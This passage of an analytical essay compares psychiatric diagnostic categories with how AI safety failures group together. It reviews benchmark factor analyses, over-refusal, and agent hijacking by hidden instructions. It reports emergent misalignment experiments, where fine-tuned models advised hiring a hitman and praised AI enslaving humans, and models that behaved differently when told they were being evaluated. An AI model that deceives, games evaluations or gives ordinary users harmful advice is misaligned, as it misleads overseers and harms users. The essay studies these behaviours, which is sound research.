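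The square of a loading is the share of variance that the factor accounts for, so inaccuracy accounts for 81% of the variance in wrong doses. A single factor would fit this table badly, because reproducing the 0.72 and the 0.56 would require high loadings on all four failures, and those loadings would imply a correlation of around 0.6 between wrong doses and slurs.

Factor analysis doesn't show that a factor causes the correlations it summarises. Income, schooling and job prestige correlate across a population, and a factor analysis would combine them into a factor like "social status", but that factor doesn't cause people's incomes. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if each test draws on its own random sample of many small, independent abilities. Two scores can also correlate because the same examiner marked both, or because one of the things measured causes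 the other.

A missing correlation is ambiguous too, because correlations depend on differences between the assistants tested. If every assistant on the market obeyed hidden instructions equally often, that failure would not correlate with any other, but it could still have the same cause as giving wrong doses.

### Psychiatric diagnoses run together

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, of the Washington University group whose criteria Spitzer borrowed for DSM-III, thought a diagnosis needed more support than symptoms that occur together. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), they proposed five kinds of evidence: a clinical description, laboratory studies, criteria that exclude other disorders, follow-up over time, and studies of patients' families. When they applied these to schizophrenia, they concluded that the cases with a good outlook were a different illness,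 not a mild form of the same one.

Later surveys found much less separation between disorders than this programme had led people to hope for. Ronald Kessler and colleagues reported in 2005 that 45% of American adults who had a mental disorder in the previous year had at least two. The manuals create part of this overlap by counting some symptoms towards more than one disorder. Poor sleep and poor concentration, for example, count towards both major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. But shared criteria can't easily explain why alcohol dependence and phobias also occur together more often than they would by chance.

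In *The p Factor* (2014), Avshalom Caspi and colleagues analysed data on about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in the early 1970s and followed to age 38. Three factors described their disorders fairly well: internalising (depression and anxiety), externalising (addiction and antisocial conduct) and thought disorder. The three factors were correlated, and a general factor accounted for much of what they shared. Caspi and colleagues named it p, by analogy with Spearman's g for general intelligence. People with higher p scores had more impaired lives and more mental illness in their families.

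The p factor is the closest psychiatric equivalent of the safety umbrella, and a general "safety factor" would share its weakness. When every correlation in a matrix is positive, a general factor will nearly always account for much of the correlation. We therefore learn little from finding one without independent evidence of what it is, and proposals for what p is range from a tendency to negative emotions to disordered thinking.

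The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium of researchers published in 2017, keeps both the broad and the narrow groupings. Symptoms and traits form syndromes, syndromes form spectra such as internalising and detachment, and a general factor may sit above the spectra. HiTOP places depression and generalised anxiety close together, which may help explain why clinicians in the DSM-5 trials agreed so poorly on both diagnoses.

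HiTOP also replaces categories with degrees, which is a separate issue from how many factors there are. *Dimensions over Categories* (2020), by Nick Haslam and colleagues, reviews 317 findings on whether a condition forms a distinct group or shades into normal variation. Findings favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring a distinct group by five to one. ICD-11 likewise replaced its old list of personality disorder types, such as paranoid and histrionic, with a single diagnosis that clinicians rate as mild, moderate or severe. They can also describe the patient on five traits, including disinhibition and negative affectivity. ICD-11 made an exception for a "borderline pattern", which it kept after clinicians and researchers objected to losing it.

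Genetic data allow a factor analysis that doesn't depend on which symptoms occur together in the same patient. Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Genetic Landscape across 14 Psychiatric Disorders*, used data on more than a million cases and found five factors that accounted for about two-thirds of the genetic variance in the average disorder. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which doctors in New York and London had divided so differently, fell under the same factor, and the border between them is weak at the level of common genetic variants. The distinction can still be useful, since the two can need different drugs. Factors of this kind also don't identify the biological mechanisms that researchers have been looking for.

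In *A Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (2017), Denny Borsboom treats a disorder as a set of symptoms that cause one another, and rejects the assumption that something behind the symptoms must explain why they occur together. Depression and anxiety would then occur together because symptoms of one can cause a shared symptom, such as poor sleep, which in turn causes symptoms of the other. A network model and a common-factor model can often fit the same correlation matrix equally well. Telling them apart requires changing one symptom and checking whether the others change too, which is far easier with an AI model than with a patient.

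### Eight safety tests and 134 models

The largest study of this sort on AI is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). It tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. Its factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score on every retained question.

They first converted each model's answers to a benchmark into a single ability score, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that the probability of a safe answer is

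P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely. Unlike a simple pass rate, the ability score gives more weight to questions that separate models sharply.

This gave eight scores for each model. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the scores but fitted badly, with an error of approximation of 0.32, when the usual limit for a close fit is 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows which benchmarks fell into each of the three factors and how each benchmark was scored.

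| Benchmark | What it tests | Who or what scores it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
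| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | BLEURT-20, a learned text score | Truthfulness |

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. At face value, this is evidence against treating "safety" as a single thing, and for treating factual error separately from other failures.

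The number of factors is less certain. Some statistical criteria favoured three and others two, and no solution fitted closely as measured by the error of approximation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted a statistical model directly to the individual answers and tested how well it predicted AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a second factor improved the predictions a great deal, a third about half as much, and a fourth only a little. A single factor did badly by every criterion, but they say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

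With the same fitted scores, about ten questions, each chosen according to a model's earlier answers, were enough to recover the full ranking on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. So these narrow categories are projectible in at least one sense, because a few refusals predict hundreds of others.

The scores can also reveal a model that behaves differently under test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only on certain questions. Selective caution produced improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones, and a statistic for such patterns flagged at least 80% of those runs. It flagged only 35% of the uniformly cautious runs, but comparing a model's score with its own earlier score caught 84% of them. Uniform caution raised ability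 by a median of 1.69, so a model's place on the refusal factor depends partly on what it has just been told. On a question with a = 1 and even odds, an increase of that size raises the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 84%.

### Three factors or three ways of marking?

The last two columns of the table match perfectly. Every benchmark on the refusal factor uses a language model as the judge, both on the contextual harm factor use string matching, and both on the truthfulness factor use a smaller learned scorer. There are 210 ways to split eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs, and only one matches the scoring methods. The match deserves attention even though it takes some judgement to put a classifier and BLEURT-20 in one family, since a classifier sorts replies into types and BLEURT-20 measures how closely a reply resembles a reference answer.

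The benchmarks' scoring methods explain the groups better than what the benchmarks test. Five benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three are on the refusal factor. The other two, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, are on factors with benchmarks that are scored the same way. If string matching misses unusually worded refusals, for example, a model that gives them will lose marks on both string-matched benchmarks, whatever their topics.

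Another possible reason is that Do-Not-Answer overlaps a little with TruthfulQA in content, because it was modelled on the risk areas of Weidinger and colleagues, which include misinformation. The refusal factor can also be explained without the judges, since a model that declines many requests should do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. This fits well with the correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between OR-Bench-Hard and the two main refusal benchmarks.

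The supplementary analyses don't settle the matter. The model fitted to individual answers checks whether questions within a benchmark measure more than one ability, but it uses the same scores, so any effect of the scoring method remains. Having one judge mark all the saved replies would test this directly. If AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer then joined the refusal factor, "contextual harm" would probably disappear, and "truthfulness" would rest on TruthfulQA alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors are summaries and not necessarily validated constructs.

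Psychologists have worried about shared methods since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to 53 models and 48 of an initial 56 benchmarks. They asked whether two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal correlated more if they had the same subject or the same format. When the only format distinction was between judge-scored benchmarks and the rest, shared format predicted the correlations well, but shared subject did not predict them at all.

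This supports the suspicion about the three factors, but less strongly than it seems to. All the judge-scored benchmarks in that comparison tested refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge, so the comparison can hardly separate format from subject. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did behave more like other multiple-choice tests, but picking the safer of two options is also a different task from refusing a request.

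The results for bias are clearer. A model's rank on one benchmark's gender questions was closer to its rank on that benchmark's race questions than to its rank on another benchmark's gender questions, so the design of the test mattered more than whom the bias was against. More generally, Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often correlated weakly, while benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge correlated strongly even across subjects. They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a subject such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

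### Refusing too much and refusing too little

If both failures depend on how strict a model is, models that comply with fewer harmful requests should refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this pattern, and so did Desai and colleagues. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models.

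With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.46 and 0.41, but that range excludes the −0.67 in the larger study. The two studies measured different things. HarmBench generally rewards a refusal, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted a reply as harmful only if it contained unsafe content, so a model could answer a toxic prompt harmlessly and pass. Many of their models also had harmful compliance rates close to zero, which leaves little room for a correlation, and a few were extreme. Airavata, a model made for India, was bad at telling the prompts apart rather than strict or permissive, since it refused 41% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones.

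Reducing one kind of error therefore doesn't necessarily increase the other. In the same study, Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both. Similarly, lowering a diagnostic test's threshold for a positive result catches more disease but causes more false alarms, while a better test can reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

The best evidence for a single factor comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which reports a factor analysis of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. The first factor was more than seven times as large as the second. Models that refused one sort of harmful request tended to refuse the others, whatever the topic. The paper takes this to mean that models refuse mainly through one shared mechanism, but the correlations alone can't establish this. The finding also covers only refusal, measured one way. It suggests that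 tests for twelve different hazards may all be measuring refusal, but a model that refuses every request for a racist joke can still give a nurse the wrong dose.

### Models that act

Benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Two test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, one tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user, and one tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target. The overall agreement between the four rankings of the models, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 1 means that all the rankings match. Four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

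Individual models ranked very differently from test to test. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on harmful tasks and rule-breaking, but the safest on AgentDojo, one of the tests of hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules, yet AgentDojo's hidden instructions worked on it every time.

However, one of the four rankings barely separated the models, because ten of the eleven in the calculation scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, the other test of hidden instructions. The study therefore can't show whether the two tests of this weakness agree. Within AgentDojo, the rankings for banking, travel, Slack and office tasks were very similar, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. Vulnerability to hidden instructions, which seemed a good candidate for a real category on philosophical grounds, at least carries over from one setting to another.

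A correlation found in a small sample of models can disappear in a larger one. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) initially tested seven models and found that those better at recognising harmless records of agent activity tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

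After controlling for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found the strongest link (0.72) between refusing harmful tasks as an agent and resisting jailbreaks. Both concern harmful compliance, so this is evidence for that narrower category and not for the umbrella category.

### How much of it is general ability?

Two failures can also rise and fall together because more capable models do better at both. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this in a few dozen models, now long superseded. It combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variance in test results among chat models. It then correlated that score with results on common safety benchmarks.

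Correlations with capability differed greatly by type of failure. TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 0.81, about as closely as the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate with each other. Three bias benchmarks had correlations between −0.37 and 0.33. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models were slightly easier to trick. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, also got worse with capability. Ren and colleagues call presenting gains in capability as gains in safety "safetywashing", and found that about half of the benchmarks they examined allowed it.

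Desai and colleagues found a similar mixture in newer models, both before and after October 2024. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, followed reasoning more closely than it followed other measures of bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at reading. Desai and colleagues list TruthfulQA under "knowledge", while Ren and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat it as a safety benchmark, so whether factual error counts as a safety failure depends on who assembles the benchmarks.

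The correlation also depends on which score is used. In the study by Wang and colleagues, balanced accuracy at spotting unsafe agent records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. The benchmark's official score was worse, because a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

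To find out whether two failures are related among equally capable models, researchers can calculate a partial correlation:

r(AB, given C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

Suppose wrong doses and exploitable scripts correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at −0.7. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.02, so capability accounts for almost all of the relationship between the two failures.

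Adjusting for capability can also reveal a relationship. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and refusal strictness, but they did not make this adjustment. Suppose truthfulness correlates with capability at 0.81 and refusal strictness correlates with it at −0.34, roughly the average Ren and colleagues found for jailbreak resistance. The partial correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness would then be about 0.5. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the figures come from different models and tests. But without the adjustment, the 0.01 does not show that truthfulness and refusal strictness are unrelated in models of similar ability.

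Developers are another possible common cause. Alibaba made 36 of the 192 models, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour varied less within a model family than between families. If one company trains all its models to be careful with facts and quick to refuse, those models will strengthen the correlation between the two, even though they reflect a single company's policy. Treating the 134 models as independent cases therefore overstates the evidence.

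### The script is missing

None of the eight benchmarks in the item response study tests whether a model writes insecure code, and neither do the other correlational studies described here. Several do test whether attackers can manipulate the model, which is a different kind of insecurity. Slurs are covered little better, since most of the tests measure whether a model refuses a harmful request or picks a stereotyped answer, not whether it insults a customer unprompted. Of the wrong dose, the slur and the login script, only the wrong dose has a fairly direct measure in the largest factor analysis.

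Some evidence suggests that whether a model writes exploitable code doesn't depend only on its general ability. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six commercial models that were good at programming. Without a reminder about security, only 21.8% of their code on average was safe. A plain request for secure code raised the figure substantially, and pointing out the specific risk in each task raised it further for every model and programming language tested. The models could evidently write safer code than they did by default. A request for accuracy wouldn't help in the same way if a model gives a wrong dose because it never learned the right one.

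## Does training a model into one failure produce the others?

If models that produce slurs also tend to write exploitable code, the correlation could come from their developers, their general ability or how their answers were graded. An experiment can rule out all three. Researchers copy a finished model and fine-tune the copies, which means training them further on a small, selected set of examples. One copy gets exploitable code and the other gets sound code. The researchers then ask both copies about topics unrelated to programming. If only the first copy starts to insult people, training on exploitable code caused the insults.

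The result can still mislead. One cause can produce two different faults, as when dropping a phone cracks the screen and breaks the microphone. A set of examples can also teach more than one thing. Thousands of replies with a hidden security hole might teach a model to write careless code or to cheat people who ask for help. Further comparisons are needed to show which lesson produced the result.

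### One drug for several diagnoses

Psychiatrists can't give people a disorder to see what else develops, so the nearest they can come is to see which disorders respond to the same treatment. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are best known as antidepressants, but *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, and serotonin and norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors for anxiety*, a statistical summary of many trials, found that they also help with anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder and stress-related disorders, which the current DSM puts in three separate chapters.

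This would be surprising if every diagnosis were a separate disease with its own cause and cure, but a shared treatment doesn't require a shared cause. Paracetamol lowers the fever of both influenza and malaria. *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder* suggests that different faults in the brain may lead to the same later disturbance, which a drug could act on. It adds that people in even a biologically sound category, such as compulsivity, may respond differently to the same drug.

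Some treatments also work for reasons that have little to do with the disorder. According to *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*, a significant part of the benefit of psychotherapy comes from things all therapies share, such as regular sessions, the patient's expectations and the relationship with the therapist. A treatment that helps several disorders is therefore better evidence of a common cause when it acts on something specific. Likewise, training that produces several failures in a model is better evidence that they share a cause when it changes something specific.

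### Six thousand pieces of bad code

The best-known experiment began with the same kind of failure as the login script. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming tasks in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In each task, a user asked for help without mentioning security, and the assistant replied with vulnerable code and no warning. For example, one user asked for a function to copy a file, and the assistant's function also gave everybody on the computer permission to alter the copy.

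After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. On subjects unrelated to code, it advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested a hitman to someone tired of their husband, and declared that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that another model judged them seriously harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.

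The control experiments by Betley and colleagues matter more for the question of categories. A copy trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did a copy trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. A taxonomy that sorts outputs would put both sets of insecure code in one category, yet only the unrequested code produced the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent the examples imply, since giving a flawed script to someone who expects a secure one is deceptive, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is not.

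They also compared these models with models trained to comply with harmful requests, which helped when users asked for something harmful but did not become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused explicit harmful requests, but gave terrible advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. Neurologists treat a similar pattern as evidence of separate mechanisms when one patient can understand speech but not produce it and another can produce speech but not understand it. Helping a criminal and harming an ordinary user therefore seem to be different failures. Since most safety benchmarks test refusal, a model could do well on them and still give ordinary users harmful advice, such as hiring a hitman.

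The experiment gives the umbrella category some support. Training on exploitable code led GPT-4o to praise Nazi ideology, which is offensive by any definition, and clearly changed its results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. But Betley and colleagues also found the fine-tuned models more willing to deceive. A model that lies and one that doesn't know the right dose both make factual errors, though probably for different reasons.

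Betley and colleagues also ran an experiment with numbers instead of code. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, to which it often added numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on nearly 15,000 of the sequences. The new copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples. Similarly, the models trained on code gave more misaligned answers when they had to format their replies as Python code.

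### Wrong advice and a toxic persona

Training a model on factual errors can also produce other failures. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Subtle errors, which are more like the nurse's wrong dose, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

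Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it while the model is running. From 2.1 million features, the team selected the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after the bad training. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned copies.

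Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour of the misaligned copies. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the villain more prominent, because a villain would be likely to give such advice, and this also brings out the villain's other habits.

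That is the sort of common cause that would support the umbrella category. But when Wang and colleagues measured different kinds of bad behaviour separately, they found that strengthening the toxic persona led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Other features, including one connected with sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. So even in a model with this general fault, illegal advice and false statements are partly controlled by different features.

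The copies trained on insecure code differed most from the others. They were less misaligned in every category, and especially less likely to give incorrect answers. They more often mentioned a wish for control or violated privacy, while the copies trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how they generated the data, so it isn't good evidence that training on code has a special effect.

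Retraining can also fix one failure more fully than another. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good examples. About 120 pieces of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The health advice worked almost as well as the code, which suggests that it acted on something general. But the copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code.

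*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar split for honesty. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The experimenters then strengthened an activation pattern associated with honesty. The MASK score rose to 79.4%, above its original level, but 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned.

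### One general fault, or closeness to the training data?

Researchers disagree about why these effects occur together. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one view, that models fine-tuned on different bad examples converge on the same internal representation of general misalignment. Its supporters think training reaches this general solution because it fits the examples better and is more stable than a narrow one. If they are right, many harms in a taxonomy would have the same underlying cause, at least in models trained this way.

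In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. They used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the centre of the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. If they are right, training on wrong doses would most affect answers to similar questions, and the effect would weaken as questions became less similar, regardless of which harm category they fell into.

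The two views are partly compatible, because a villainous character might come out more strongly when a question resembles the examples that brought it out. The failure to transfer is harder to reconcile with a single fault, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that weakening one feature in Google's Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to around 1%, whether the bad training had been medical, legal or about security. But the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 did not reverse it across all three subjects. Several features could produce misalignment, and they produced different sorts, from boasts about world domination to lectures on how women should behave.

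### What swearing does

These experiments start from bad code or bad advice, but an informal one started from obscenity, a form of offensiveness. The experimenter had a small Llama 3.1 model write short encyclopaedia-style answers, and had another model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out rewrites that were hostile or inaccurate. The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the roughly 2,000 remaining rewrites and another on the polite originals, then asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code experiment.

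An automatic judge rated many of the swearing model's answers as badly misaligned. The experimenter read the 75 with the worst ratings and found only ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. The polite copy gave no malicious answers. Most of the swearing model's answers sounded like a person who swears a lot. For example, it cursed heavily while asking a bored user what exactly was boring, and many of its plans for ruling the world called for a global minimum wage and heavy taxes on the rich.

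One person's reading of 75 answers can't establish much, even though the experimenter's relatives checked ten of them. Still, the result suggests that training a model to be obscene need not make it malicious, although many taxonomies put obscene and demeaning output close together. The screening had removed insults, so training on them could have a very different effect. The experiment also shows how categories can seem correlated by mistake, because a judge that marks answers down for bad language will rate offensive models as dangerous too.

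### Eight behaviours measured separately

Most experiments on emergent misalignment combine all the behaviours they measure into a single rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on each of thirteen bad datasets, giving 104 combinations. They tested the resulting models on 3,202 items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training. For comparison, they also trained copies on good examples, which answered the same prompts as the bad ones in all but one case.

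They express each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model's rate of false answers rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table gives the average shifts.

| Behaviour | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
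| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |

Every behaviour got worse after the bad training, but hardly any did after the good training. Loss of general ability explains little of this, because changes in ability correlated only weakly with changes in hallucination (−0.27) and discrimination (−0.04). So narrow training can increase both factual error and offensiveness, which is some evidence that they share a cause.

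The usual single rate, the share of misaligned answers to the eight original questions, correlated well with the average shift (0.84). It was much less informative about which behaviours had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, and in 68% of these pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

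After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0% on the original questions, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues found with GPT-4o. But the discrimination score shifted by 0.18. Part of that shift may come from training on any kind of code. The secure code used for comparison answered different prompts, and Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 on average after training on that secure code, while no other copy trained on good examples shifted by more than 0.09.

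Domingues and colleagues also estimated how many independent dimensions the eight shifts contain. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, divides the variance in the shifts among eight components. If λ is the variance of each component, the effective number of dimensions is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This gives 8 when the components have equal variance and 1 when a single component has all of it. The result was 1.63. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, with all eight behaviours rising together. The second, at 9.8%, was mainly deception, and the third, at 4.1%, was mainly help with weapons.

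This is weaker support for one general factor, much like the p factor in psychiatry, than it first appears, because Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile before the calculation. That removed the typical differences between training on bad code and training on bad advice, and left mainly the differences between the eight models, which were very large. Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B had one of 0.001, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture.

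The first component may reflect how deeply fine-tuning affects a model rather than a common mechanism behind the eight behaviours. Similarly, if patients absorb different amounts of the same pill, those who absorb the most will tend to have both the worst headaches and the worst nausea, even if the pill causes the two in different ways. The figure of 1.63 dimensions therefore doesn't negate the 40.5% of unexplained variance, because that percentage includes the differences between datasets.

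EMERGE also can't show whether a model trained to give wrong doses starts to write insecure code, because insecure code is one of its training sets but not one of the eight behaviours it measures.

### How the failures ordinarily arise

Developers don't normally train a model on 6,000 deliberate errors. The ordinary causes of the three failures look different from those in the experiments and from each other.

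Factual error is partly a by-product of learning to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model which predicts text well should be expected to state falsehoods sometimes, even under ideal conditions. A model can learn the style of court case citations from thousands of examples, but the style of a citation doesn't show whether the case exists. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that gaps in the data guarantee some error, and that the way people score models can increase it.

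Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a dose correctly scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A developer who trains for high scores on such tests will tend to get a model that guesses.

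Exploitable code has a more mundane origin. Public code contains many unchecked database queries, and a model trained on it learns to write them too. Ordinary coding tests do little to correct this, even in models that can write safer code on request, because the tests usually check whether a program works, not whether an attacker could break it.

Offensive output comes largely from offensive text in the training data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) showed that early language models could produce toxic text even when continuing a harmless sentence, and found a good deal of toxic material in the web text used to train such models. Later training to be polite suppresses toxic output but may not remove the underlying tendency. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found many stories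 about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political commentary, often from blogs and fan pages.

Ordinarily, then, the model gives the wrong dose because it is guessing, writes the script that way because it learned a bad habit, and produces the slur because it is repeating language from its training data. None of these failures requires a general tendency to do harm. Training helps cause all three, but it also helps cause the model's correct answers.

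### Do honest mistakes spread?

Training on deliberately bad data can show that a model is capable of linking code, advice and malice. Whether the link operates in ordinary models depends on whether training on honest mistakes has the same effect. The educational control gives a reason to doubt that it does, because training on the same flawed code did not cause failures in other areas when the user had asked for that code.

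Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, using 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software projects and poor answers that members of the public had given to mathematical questions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent. Among the models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. Training on good human code and answers had almost the same effect as training on bad ones, and neither activated the toxic persona much.

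Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents full of villainy, after cleaning them up and adding suitable questions. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers at most 4.58% of the time, and in that case about a third of its answers were incoherent. When it was instead trained on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material, the rate rose to 10.42%, with under 10% incoherent. Training on human-written text about villains therefore also causes little broader misalignment. The vulnerable functions may have had little effect because of how people write, and not because the mistakes were honest.

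One further result counts slightly against this worry. Wang and colleagues saw less misalignment when GPT-4o had lightly reworded the answers in four of the human datasets. But light rewording may not be enough to turn human text into the kind that makes misalignment spread.

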